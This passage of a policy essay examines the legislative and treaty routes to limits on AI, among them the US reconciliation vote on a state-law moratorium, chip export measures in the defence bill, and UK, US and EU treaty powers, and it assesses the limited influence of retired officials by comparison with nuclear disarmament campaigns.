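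Republicans had put the clause in a budget bill to avoid the 60-vote rule, because an ordinary bill would have needed Democratic votes it was very unlikely to get. Under a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate limits debate on certain budget bills to 20 hours, so they can pass with a simple majority. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other aim, so Senate Republicans tied the clause to federal broadband money.

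Reconciliation also took away the leaders' usual power to prevent a vote. After the 20 hours of debate run out, senators can keep offering amendments, and the Senate votes on them one after another, often through the night. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed on a compromise with Cruz but abandoned it because she thought it did not protect children and artists well enough. She then joined Cantwell, Susan Collins and Ed Markey in proposing to remove the clause, which they could do without the consent of a committee chair or the majority leader, and without 60 votes.

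Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* lists at least four Republicans on record against the moratorium clause by Monday night: Blackburn, Collins, Hawley and Rand Paul. If all 47 Democrats also opposed it, there were 51 votes to remove it. Once the clause was sure to lose, every senator who voted except Thom Tillis voted to remove it, including Cruz, who insisted that his deal "would have passed easily".

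The result therefore overstates how many senators opposed the clause, and it is even weaker evidence that 99 senators would vote for limits on AI. Mike Rounds, a Republican who supported blocking state laws, was complaining about the drafting when he told Privacy Daily that the final text was "simply not workable". Opponents of the clause also had the easier task, because they were keeping existing law. Supporters of a new federal limit on AI would have to change the law and overcome the 60-vote rule.

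The vote does show the power of a must-pass bill, one that leaders cannot let fail. This one carried tax cuts that Republicans badly wanted, so they could not drop it to avoid an awkward vote on AI. The House accepted the Senate's version two days later, and Trump signed it on 4 July without the clause, which the White House had supported. A president may likewise accept a limit on AI that he dislikes if it is part of a package he wants.

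Supporters of limits would find reconciliation hard to use, however. The Byrd rule would almost certainly block a ban on superintelligence because the ban's purpose has little to do with the budget. A tax on very large training runs might survive, but it would have to raise substantial revenue, and the president would still have to sign the bill.

### Chips and the defence bill

The other obvious vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the armed forces and authorises their spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The armed services committees write the first versions, but other members add measures that would have difficulty passing on their own. Leaders of the two committees then settle a final text, and each chamber normally votes on it without a chance to remove individual sections.

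A member who dislikes an AI provision in the final text has to accept it or vote against the whole defence bill. But the negotiators of that text can quietly remove a provision without a vote.

This happened in 2025 to the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the bill, but negotiators left it out after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it with White House support. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the measure, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

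Banks tried again in 2026. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that he had got a new measure into the Senate's defence bill. By then supporters were trying to add three chip measures, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, covered China's protest. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out what they would do:

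- The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies selling chips of the Blackwell class, one generation ahead of those Washington allows into China case by case, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also deal with Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in data centres abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced AI chips sent overseas.
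- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to bring their own rules into line. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so that companies would need American permission instead.

Lawmakers and advocates quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) said Congress was more likely to pass the measures because of reports in November that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese agent. The former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt was not persuaded, and argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the defence bill should protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

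On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed. His committee oversees export controls, and by custom the negotiators ask the chairs of the relevant committees before including a measure from outside the armed services committees. Adding a proposal to the defence bill therefore gets it through a floor vote, but a committee chair can still hold it up. Congress had not yet passed the final text, which Bloomberg expected to appear within days.

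Trump could still veto the package, but Congress could override him, as it did after he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020. He had objected partly because the bill did not repeal a law that shields online platforms from lawsuits. In the only override of his first term, the House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13. Members who would not normally defy a president of their own party did so for a bill that included pay for the troops.

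The chip measures restrict what China can buy, so they fit the argument about staying ahead of China that Johnson and Cruz make against regulation. A compute cap would conflict with that argument, which makes the measures a weaker model for limits on AI at home, although Congress did use a must-pass spending bill in a similar way to restrict nuclear tests in 1992. Of the three measures, the Chip Security Act is the most useful to people who want a cap, because a government that knows where the chips are could more easily check who is training what. But it would track exported chips, and the leading American developers do most of their training on chips that never leave the country.

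Senators have also tried to use the defence bill for a measure closer to safety. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that they had sought to relax competition law for AI companies. Rival companies that agreed to slow down could otherwise risk breaking that law. An exemption might therefore make a voluntary pause easier, but it would not compel anyone to stop.

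## Executive control of treaties and foreign policy

A compute cap passed by Congress or Parliament would apply only within that country. American law could limit training runs in American data centres, but a developer in China could still train larger models. A global cap needs an agreement between governments, with some way for each to check the others' data centres, and legislators cannot make that agreement themselves. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their countries, as can officials with the right written authority. A statement in favour of a cap would not bind any country, even if most members of every parliament in the world signed it.

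### Negotiating, signing, approving and changing the law

A treaty usually goes through five steps before companies have to obey it. First, governments negotiate a text. They then sign it, which endorses the text but, under most major treaties, does not yet bind them to its obligations. Next, the legislature approves the treaty if the constitution requires its consent. The executive can then ratify the treaty by formally telling the other countries that it accepts the obligations. The US Senate approves treaties but does not ratify them, although newspapers often report that it does, and the president may still decide not to ratify a treaty the Senate has approved. Finally, the legislature normally has to put the treaty into domestic law, because most treaties place duties on states and not on companies.

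| Act | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | Ministers | President | Usually the Commission, once the Council authorises it |
| Sign | Ministers | President | Council decides |
| Approve | Parliament can object, and the Commons can delay | Two-thirds of senators present, for a treaty | Council, with the European Parliament's consent to most major agreements |
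| Put into domestic law | Parliament, by an Act | Congress, unless the treaty's own terms apply directly | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal, unless the treaty's own terms apply directly |

In September 2024 Britain signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has not ratified it. Lord Clement-Jones asked on 3 February 2026 when the UK would do so. Lord Leong, for the government, listed the international bodies that Britain works with and gave no date (Hansard, 2026). Ministers can delay even a mild agreement like this one, which contains no caps or bans, for as long as they like.

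### Ministers and treaties in Britain

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers they use in the Crown's name without an Act of Parliament. They don't need Parliament's permission to open talks, choose their aims or sign the treaty.

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires ministers to lay a treaty before both Houses of Parliament and wait 21 sitting days, usually five weeks or more, before ratifying it. If the Commons votes against the treaty in that time, ministers must explain in writing why they still want to ratify it, and another 21 sitting days begin. The Commons can vote against it again, in theory indefinitely. A Lords vote against the treaty only obliges ministers to explain themselves.

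The Commons has apparently never used this power. The Act does not guarantee a debate or a vote, and ministers control most of the Commons timetable, so MPs who oppose a treaty may not get to vote on it before the time runs out. In January 2024 the Lords voted by 214 to 171 to ask the government not to ratify its asylum agreement with Rwanda until more safeguards were in place, but ministers ratified it that April.

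A treaty does not change the law inside the UK. If the prime minister ratified a treaty that capped the size of AI training runs, a company in London could still exceed the cap without committing an offence, although the UK might then be in breach of the treaty. Parliament would have to pass an Act to bind the company.

In the Miller case of January 2017, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to three that ministers could not use the prerogative to start Britain's departure from the European Union, because leaving would remove rights that people held in domestic law. The court explained that ministers can use the prerogative to make and end treaties only because treaties do not change domestic law. If treaties did, ministers could use the prerogative to legislate without Parliament. In March 2017, Parliament passed a short Act to authorise the notice of withdrawal.

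The judgment protects Parliament's control over British law but gives it no power to start a negotiation. MPs could stop a compute cap agreed by treaty from taking effect in Britain by refusing to pass the Act implementing it, but they could not bring about such a treaty by voting for one, however large the majority.

### The president and the Senate

Article II of the US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the Senate's advice and consent, which requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 attend, that is 67 votes, the same number the Senate needs to override a veto. The House doesn't vote on treaties, but it does vote on any law needed to carry them out.

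In recent decades, presidents have made most international agreements as executive agreements, which do not need the two-thirds Senate vote required for treaties. Congress approves some by ordinary majorities in both chambers, as it did in 1972 with the interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. The president makes others alone, relying on existing laws or on the office's own powers.

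A president can make an international agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote in 2016. Donald Trump took the United States out, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. A compute cap made this way might last only until the next change of president, and other governments would take that into account when deciding how much to give up for it.

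An international cap on the computing power used to train AI would have trouble binding companies without legislation. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty that does not take effect by its own terms needs an Act of Congress before American courts can enforce it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying its bans to private companies until October 1998. A president might enforce part of a compute cap with existing powers, such as control over chip exports, but would need Congress to set criminal penalties for training runs in the United States.

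### Two arms treaties that the Senate never approved

Two nuclear treaties show how much easier it is for senators to block an agreement than to secure one. President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, kept it in committee for two years. Democrats demanded a vote, and in autumn 1999 the majority leader, Trent Lott, gave them one at short notice.

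Supporters soon realised they would lose. Former officials wrote to senators on both sides, and 62 senators signed a letter asking Lott to postpone the vote. A few Republicans objected to a delay, and on 13 October the treaty failed by 48 votes to 51, with one senator voting "present", well short of the roughly two-thirds it needed. The letter is another example of how counting signatures can mislead, since 62 senators asked for a delay but only 48 voted for the treaty.

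The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, ratify it, and it is still not in force. The vote therefore held up the rule for other countries as well as for the United States.

SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, never reached a vote in the full Senate. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, and the Foreign Relations Committee backed it that November by only nine votes to six. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to put it aside. It was already in doubt whether the treaty had enough votes, so it might have failed even without the invasion.

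Both governments nonetheless said they would respect the limits, and the United States broadly did so under two presidents, until the second, Ronald Reagan, abandoned them in 1986. The Senate had not approved the treaty and did not decide when the limits ended.

Senators can sometimes do more than reject treaties. In June 1948 they passed the Vandenberg Resolution, by 64 votes to 4, which advised the president to pursue defence pacts with other countries, and the NATO treaty followed within a year. But the State Department had helped write the resolution because it wanted such a pact, so senators were strengthening a policy the administration already had.

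### Ordering a government to negotiate

Legislators who want a treaty could try passing a law that tells the executive to seek one. Whether Congress may do this is disputed.

The case for letting Congress order the president to begin international talks starts from the president's duty to carry out the laws. Congress regulates foreign trade, pays for diplomacy and creates many of the jobs that diplomats hold. Its trade laws also list aims for trade talks, and presidents have largely followed those aims. On this view, an order to begin talks is like any other instruction from Congress, as long as the president remains free to decide what to sign.

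In Curtiss-Wright (1936), however, the Supreme Court wrote that Congress is "powerless to invade" the field of negotiation. The remark was not needed to decide the case, which concerned arms sales, but lawyers for presidents have quoted it ever since. They also argue that a negotiator under orders to reach a deal has little reason to hold out for a good one, and that the other side knows this.

In Zivotofsky v. Kerry (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a provision of a 2002 law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel recorded as their birthplace on their passports. Presidents had declined to recognise any country's sovereignty over the city, and the Court held that only the president can recognise foreign governments and their territory. The opinion also described negotiating treaties as the president's job. But the justices declined to accept the government's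 much wider claim to exclusive control of diplomacy, and noted that Congress makes the laws even where they touch on foreign affairs.

A lower court has ruled more directly on whether Congress can order the executive to negotiate. In 1989 Congress told the secretary of state to begin talks on protecting sea turtles from shrimp nets. Campaigners sued, saying the government had done too little. In Earth Island Institute v. Christopher (1993), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the order, holding that it intruded on the president's powers.

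Presidents usually sign laws containing clauses that direct foreign policy, and announce that they will treat those clauses as advice. George W. Bush did this in 2002 with a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel listed as their birthplace on their passports. They got that choice only in 2020, after Trump had recognised the city as Israel's capital. Obama said in March 2009 that he would not let parts of a spending bill limit how he negotiated with foreign governments and international organisations. When he made a similar claim that summer about the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, the House voted 429 to 2 to withhold money unless the administration complied.

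Congress has more success when the president wants something from it. Presidents follow its aims in trade talks largely because Congress has offered them a quick vote on the finished deal, without amendments. Such an offer would mean little to a president who does not want an AI agreement. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The new Democratic majorities can hold hearings on a treaty and pay for research into how to verify one, but they almost certainly cannot make Trump negotiate it.

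Parliament is in a stronger legal position, because an Act overrides the royal prerogative. In September 2019, MPs who opposed leaving the European Union without a deal took control of the Commons timetable and passed an Act ordering Boris Johnson to request a delay. The Act included the text of the letter he had to send. Johnson sent it unsigned, with a second letter arguing that a delay would be a mistake, but the EU still granted the delay. The government had lost its majority, which was unusual, and the Act worked partly because it required a single letter by a fixed date.

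ControlAI's draft of Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence would also require the home secretary to "seek to secure" an agreement on a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to draw in countries that do not join. The home secretary could arguably meet that duty by raising the subject at a summit and reporting that other governments were not interested. Judges would probably be reluctant to decide whether the home secretary had tried hard enough.

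The drafters seem to have recognised the problem, because they added duties that are easier to check. Ministers would have to convene or co-convene at least one ministerial meeting every six months and report to Parliament each year on their attempts to negotiate. The first report would have to state the government's negotiating aims and say which international forums might suit them. A reluctant government could put little effort into the meetings, but the reports would at least give MPs something to question ministers about. Giving the job to the home secretary is odd, since the Foreign Office normally leads on treaties.

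### The European Parliament's limited part

Members of the European Parliament usually cannot introduce laws, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing them. A majority of all members can ask the Commission for a proposal, but it can refuse if it gives reasons. A member who signed a pledge for a compute cap would need the Commission to propose a law before there was any text to vote on.

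Governments and the Commission likewise control treaties. The Council, which represents the member states, authorises the talks, the Commission usually conducts them, and the Council decides whether to sign and conclude the agreement. Parliament must be kept informed throughout, and most important agreements need its consent, but it can only accept or reject the text.

The European Parliament has used this veto effectively. In July 2012, members rejected ACTA, an agreement on counterfeiting and copyright, by 478 votes to 39, and the EU never joined it. In February 2010, they had rejected an agreement giving American investigators access to European bank-transfer data. The EU and the United States then negotiated a version with more safeguards, which Parliament accepted that July. A refusal can therefore improve an agreement if the governments still want one. Parliament could demand stricter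 limits in an AI treaty in the same way, but only after others had negotiated the treaty.

### The Lords debate a moratorium

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the British government on 29 January 2026 what plans it had for an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. ControlAI had helped him prepare. He asked it as a question for short debate, a format that does not allow a vote, and speakers were asked to stop after four minutes (Hansard, 2026).

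Hunt's main evidence was that rivals had made arms agreements in times at least as tense, including a nuclear treaty in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two dozen countries signed it at first, and it took until 2009 for every member of the United Nations to ratify it, although he told peers that every country had signed within two years. The speed of the negotiations, which took about nine months, is the more useful comparison.

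Ten peers spoke before the minister, and only about half backed an international moratorium or ban. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium "would be unenforceable" and wanted the government to consult on making companies open their models to testing. Lord Patel also doubted that moratoriums work and preferred cooperation with countries that had begun to regulate, such as South Korea. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, from Hunt's party, hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. A supporter had called the debate and a campaign group had briefed for it, so a wider sample of peers would probably have been less supportive.

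Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former diplomat, called a moratorium highly desirable but did not think it possible in the short term while Trump was president. In the meantime, she wanted British rules, which would not need other countries' agreement, requiring companies to report what they were developing and how they used it, and to have those reports audited.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, committed to neither a moratorium nor a law. She listed Britain's work with other countries on testing AI and said that being competitive in AI would keep the country safest. Eight months later, in a written answer to Lord Goldsmith published by UK Parliament, the Foreign Office cited information-sharing between AI security institutes and a testing network that includes the United States, the EU and France. It did not mention treaty talks.

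### Burnham's four principles

By then Burnham had offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI, in a speech to the United Nations hours after Trump's. He proposed principles for those standards on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. It also says that AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept out of the hands of bad actors. In UK Parliament's *Oral evidence* (2026), Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI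 companies.

The four principles don't include a compute cap, a pause or a ban. The principle on human control could lead to a ban if governments applied it strictly, because nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence, but they could also satisfy it by promising to install an off switch. Burnham did mention a danger close to the one that worries ControlAI. The AI Security Institute had written to him the day before to say that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to control it.

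Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He also accepted that governments might have to begin applying safeguards before the summit. Ten days earlier, the government had responded to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' call for an AI law by stressing the role of existing regulators.

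The compact will probably be a political declaration rather than a treaty, since the G20 normally issues declarations that do not bind its members in law. The 2010 Act on treaties would then not apply, so ministers would not have to lay the compact before Parliament or wait 21 days. MPs who signed a call for binding regulation might get a non-binding declaration that they had no formal chance to reject.

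Such a declaration might still be worth having. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and governments sometimes agree on general wording before they agree on limits. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained no targets for cutting chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. But Trump would have to accept the declaration, and Burnham would probably need to drop some of its content to get his consent.

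### Must a treaty come first?

The argument that Britain should wait for an international agreement before setting its own limits on AI depends on several claims, some stronger than others.

One objection to British limits on AI is that they would miss most of the leading developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees that most of the most advanced models are built by firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. British law would reach Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but a British compute cap would still not cover most frontier training. ControlAI's draft would not change that, since it exempts work done wholly abroad.

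The claim is much weaker for other kinds of rule. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes people using AI to make sexualised fake images of women and girls, to profile prisoners and to flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Those harms happen in Britain wherever a company trained the model, and British courts can deal with the people responsible there. A country can also set conditions for selling a model there, as the EU does. In the United States the claim mostly fails even for a compute cap, because so many of the leading developers are there.

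Supporters of a treaty-first approach also argue that limits would push development towards more dangerous countries. Lord Markham told the January debate that superintelligence would need fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium might hand victory to North Korea or al-Qaeda. Al-Qaeda is a poor example, because the largest training runs need vast numbers of scarce chips and as much electricity as a city, which a terrorist group could not obtain or easily conceal. The worry still has some basis, since China is a serious rival and better training methods may make large data centres less necessary.

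The amount of work that would move abroad depends on the rule. A duty to report accidents is unlikely to make a company leave London, but the risk of life in prison for its researchers might well. Parliament could make companies less likely to leave by passing a ban that took effect only when named countries had passed their own. Britain did something similar with the nuclear test ban treaty. In March 1998 it passed an Act to carry out the treaty, left ministers to choose when the Act would take effect, and ratified the treaty the next month. A delayed ban would cost companies little at first, but for the same reason it would put little pressure on other governments.

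A treaty-first policy also works only if an agreement comes soon enough; otherwise it leaves no limits at all. Burnham's target is a year away, and he expects only principles by then. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to come into force after it opened for signature, and the test ban treaty has still not done so after three decades. Even a quick agreement would need an Act before it bound anyone in Britain, so ministers could save time by drafting the Act now. British law allows them to negotiate while a bill goes through Parliament. The business committee wants domestic law and an international convention together, and ControlAI's draft also combines the two.

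The last claim is that a country which limits itself first has nothing left to trade. Arms control offers some support for this. In August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping an American missile defence system. Richard Nixon's administration argued that the system gave Moscow a reason to negotiate, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. If Congress had already cancelled the system, the Soviet Union might have conceded less. An American president could similarly argue for keeping American AI companies free of limits until China accepts limits too.

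Britain has much less to bargain with, and domestic law can also help a negotiator. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 1988 that leaders bargain with foreign governments and their own legislatures at the same time. A negotiator whose legislature will accept only strict terms can more believably refuse weak ones. But the terms may become so strict that nobody agrees to them.

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a treaty that a domestic law helped bring about. The United States banned most aerosols containing ozone-damaging chemicals in 1978. By the mid-1980s American manufacturers expected further rules at home and came to support international limits, partly so that foreign competitors would be restricted too. American diplomats therefore had industry's backing when they pressed the Europeans, including a reluctant Britain. The sea turtle law worked in a similar way.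 The courts would not enforce the law's order to negotiate, but it also banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles, and several countries in the Americas joined the United States in a turtle convention in 1996.

The size of the American market made both laws more powerful. Britain's market is smaller, so a British law would have to persuade mostly by example. Lord Hunt offered a hopeful case, which he credited to the Conservative Baroness Harding. In 1984 a British committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, long before anyone could keep one alive to that age. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it without a treaty. But the 14-day limit stopped nobody from doing profitable work at the time. A ban on superintelligence would face companies already spending heavily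 to build it.

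## The limited reach of retired officials

Only a serving government can negotiate an AI treaty, but many of the best-known people asking for one are former ministers, generals and diplomats. They can speak more freely than they could in office, and journalists like to quote them. Their names make a campaign look powerful, although they lost most of their power when they left office.

### What leaves with the office

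A former minister no longer helps decide which bills the government introduces or which treaties it seeks, and loses the civil servants who did the research and drafting. Former ministers also stop receiving secret information. By convention, former British ministers may reread papers they handled in office, but they do not see newer ones. Some former American officials keep a security clearance, but the president can cancel it. In January 2025 Trump cancelled the clearances of about 50 former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter about Hunter Biden's laptop during the 2020 election campaign.

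Former officials keep their reputation, their contacts and the interest of the press. How long that reputation remains useful depends on the subject. Des Browne, Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, called for a ban on superintelligence in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an article for RUSI, a London defence think tank. He wrote that secret information about the destruction a nuclear war would cause had made him feel the responsibility of nuclear powers. On AI he relied on public warnings from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. His career makes him a good judge of how governments handle dangerous weapons, but not of what the newest models can do.

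Browne wrote the article as he retired from the House of Lords. Former officials without a seat can publish articles, lobby old colleagues and give evidence to committees that invite them. Most retired American officials are in this position, although the Senate lets its former members onto the floor unless they are lobbyists.

British former ministers who become peers can still speak, vote and propose amendments. In a debate on 8 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Zac Goldsmith asked whether data centres should need emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do, and Arlene Foster pressed ministers on Labour's manifesto promise. Peers could not vote on anything that day, but Alex Sobel put a version of the shutdown idea into his kill switch amendment a few months later. Some of the former ministers on ControlAI's list of supporters, such as Sir John Whittingdale and Anneliese Dodds,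 are still MPs and can vote on any bill that reaches the Commons.

Other former officials take jobs in industry. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI in December 2025. British rules normally tell former ministers not to lobby the government for two years, but the rules are weak, and a company can still benefit from a former minister's knowledge of how ministers think. Matt Clifford, who had advised prime ministers on AI, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds research. Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, asked what assessment of conflicts of interest had come before that decision and how the government would stop commercially valuable information from leaking.

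Governments also hire retired officials for particular tasks, which again gives the officials some staff and access to secret information. They still only advise, and ministers can ignore their advice.

### Fifteen former ministers write to Burnham

Fifteen former ministers signed the September letter to Andy Burnham. Robin Butler, who ran the civil service until 1998 and knew well how Whitehall makes decisions, also signed.

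Former ministers had led the campaign before, with little success. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* named Browne and Goldsmith as leading figures in ControlAI's December 2025 push. It also reported that Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models. The technology department replied that the law already regulated AI.

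Berry was the AI minister in 2023 and 2024, when the Conservative government chose to leave AI to existing regulators. He may have changed his mind as the technology improved, or wanted rules all along and been unable to say so. Either way, he was most outspoken after leaving office, when he could no longer ask officials to draft a bill.

The government refused the letter's request to support Sobel's superintelligence bill. The request to pursue a treaty through the G20 had slightly more success. Burnham offered to broker global standards later in September, and in November he announced four principles and a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Budget had also allocated £500 million to testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. None of these measures commits the government to the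 treaty against superintelligence that the signers had requested.

It is hard to credit the letter with much of this. Ahmed reported in July, six weeks before the letter, that Burnham had appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet. ControlAI had already briefed the prime minister's office. Burnham credited others, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before announcing his principles. He also told Byrne that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

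The government's announcement does not mention the September letter. This does not prove that the letter had no influence, since prime ministers rarely admit to being influenced by a letter they rejected in public. The signers may have made the subject seem more respectable, or made it easier for ministers who were already worried to speak up, but there is no direct evidence of either.

Burnham did read aloud from a different letter, in which the AI Security Institute warned about AI outpacing human control but stressed how uncertain this was. Unlike the former ministers, the institute's staff had current evidence from their own tests. Burnham's office may have wanted a letter to support an announcement it was already planning, but it still chose one from serving officials.

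### Four elder statesmen against nuclear weapons

The best-known appeal by retired officials, *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 4 January 2007. Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2007) argued that relying on nuclear weapons for deterrence was becoming more dangerous as more countries, and perhaps terrorists, acquired them. They wanted the United States to persuade the other nuclear powers to make abolition a shared goal, and to start with practical steps.

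George Shultz and Henry Kissinger had been secretaries of state under Republican presidents. William Perry had been a Democratic defence secretary, and Sam Nunn a Democratic senator who chaired the Armed Services Committee. The Carnegie Endowment (2008), a Washington think tank, noted that earlier appeals by elder statesmen had mostly been ignored, including a 1999 article by Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator who was then 92. The four men's article drew a much larger response, probably because Kissinger's name on it was a surprise and because neither party could dismiss the group as belonging to the other.

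In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. The following month he received the four retired officials in the Oval Office and afterward credited them with having "helped inspire" the policies in that speech, an unusually clear acknowledgement from a president (Obama 2009, *Remarks Following a Meeting on the United States Nonproliferation Policy*).

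Obama had his own reasons to praise the four, though. He had been interested in disarmament since he was a student and had worked on securing weapons as a senator. He told reporters that nobody would accuse the four of being dreamers, a charge his critics were making against him. The article may therefore have mattered more as political cover for a president who already agreed with it than as a source of new ideas.

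The authors listed eight steps. Seven are specific enough to compare with what happened next.

| Step in the 2007 article | What governments had done by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give leaders more warning time before a launch | The United States kept its land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes |
| Cut nuclear forces substantially | The United States and Russia agreed lower limits in 2010, which expired in February 2026 |
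| Eliminate short-range weapons meant for forward bases | The United States kept nuclear bombs in Europe and introduced a newer model |
| Ratify the nuclear test ban treaty | No president asked the Senate to vote on it again |
| Secure weapons and nuclear material everywhere | Leaders held four summits from 2010 to 2016, and over a dozen countries gave up their highly enriched uranium |
| Control uranium enrichment and guarantee fuel supplies | The International Atomic Energy Agency opened a fuel reserve in Kazakhstan in 2017 |
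| Stop making nuclear material for weapons | Governments never began negotiating a treaty |

The 2010 treaty, New START, cut each side's limit on deployed long-range warheads from 2,200 to 1,550, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'The Partnership' review*, which found little other progress. An earlier treaty was due to expire in December 2009, so any president would have had reason to negotiate a successor. The article more plausibly influenced the security summits, because Obama announced that effort in the Prague speech.

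The fuel reserve has the clearest link to one of the authors. In September 2006, before the article appeared, Nunn's Nuclear Threat Initiative offered $50 million towards the reserve, with money from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments gave another $100 million, which they did. Nunn, a retired senator, had an organisation and money as well as a famous name, and he was asking governments for much less than the abolition of nuclear weapons.

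The four also became more cautious. In January 2010 they published "How to Protect our Nuclear Deterrent", reprinted in Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2024). In *Statement by George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger, and Sam Nunn*, which dealt with New START, they wrote that abolition would be "a longterm and very difficult undertaking", so near-term steps mattered more. Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, partly to win Republican votes for the treaty. The abolition campaign thus helped to pass a modest treaty, which was accompanied by more money for nuclear weapons.

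Browne was in office when the article appeared. In March 2007 he helped to persuade MPs to replace Britain's nuclear-armed submarines. In February 2008 he told diplomats in Geneva that Britain wanted to be a "disarmament laboratory", where scientists would work out how to verify that a country had dismantled its warheads. As a serving minister he could assign officials and money to this work, but he also had to defend a government that was keeping its nuclear weapons.

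### The generals' statement of 1996

Retired officers had made a similar appeal a decade earlier. On 5 December 1996 about 60 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries called for much smaller nuclear arsenals, for gradually taking the remaining weapons off alert, and for a declared goal of eliminating them. The American leaders of the effort were Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, and Lee Butler, who had commanded all American long-range nuclear forces until 1994.

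President Clinton did not adopt the goal. In November 1997 he issued new guidance for nuclear war planning, which dropped the Reagan-era aim of prevailing in a long nuclear war but kept nuclear weapons as a cornerstone of American defence for the indefinite future. Serving officers had reportedly wanted to drop that aim because it required more warheads than planned treaties would allow, so the change is weak evidence of the statement's influence.

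As commander, Lee Butler reviewed the war plan and, by his account, removed thousands of targets from it. After he retired, he had better press coverage and a more radical message, but he no longer had the authority to remove targets.

### Are retirees better at blocking than winning?

Nitze's career seems to support the idea that former officials are better at stopping agreements than at securing them. In 1979 he was one of the most effective opponents of the SALT II treaty, but his 1999 call to abolish nuclear weapons was not taken up.

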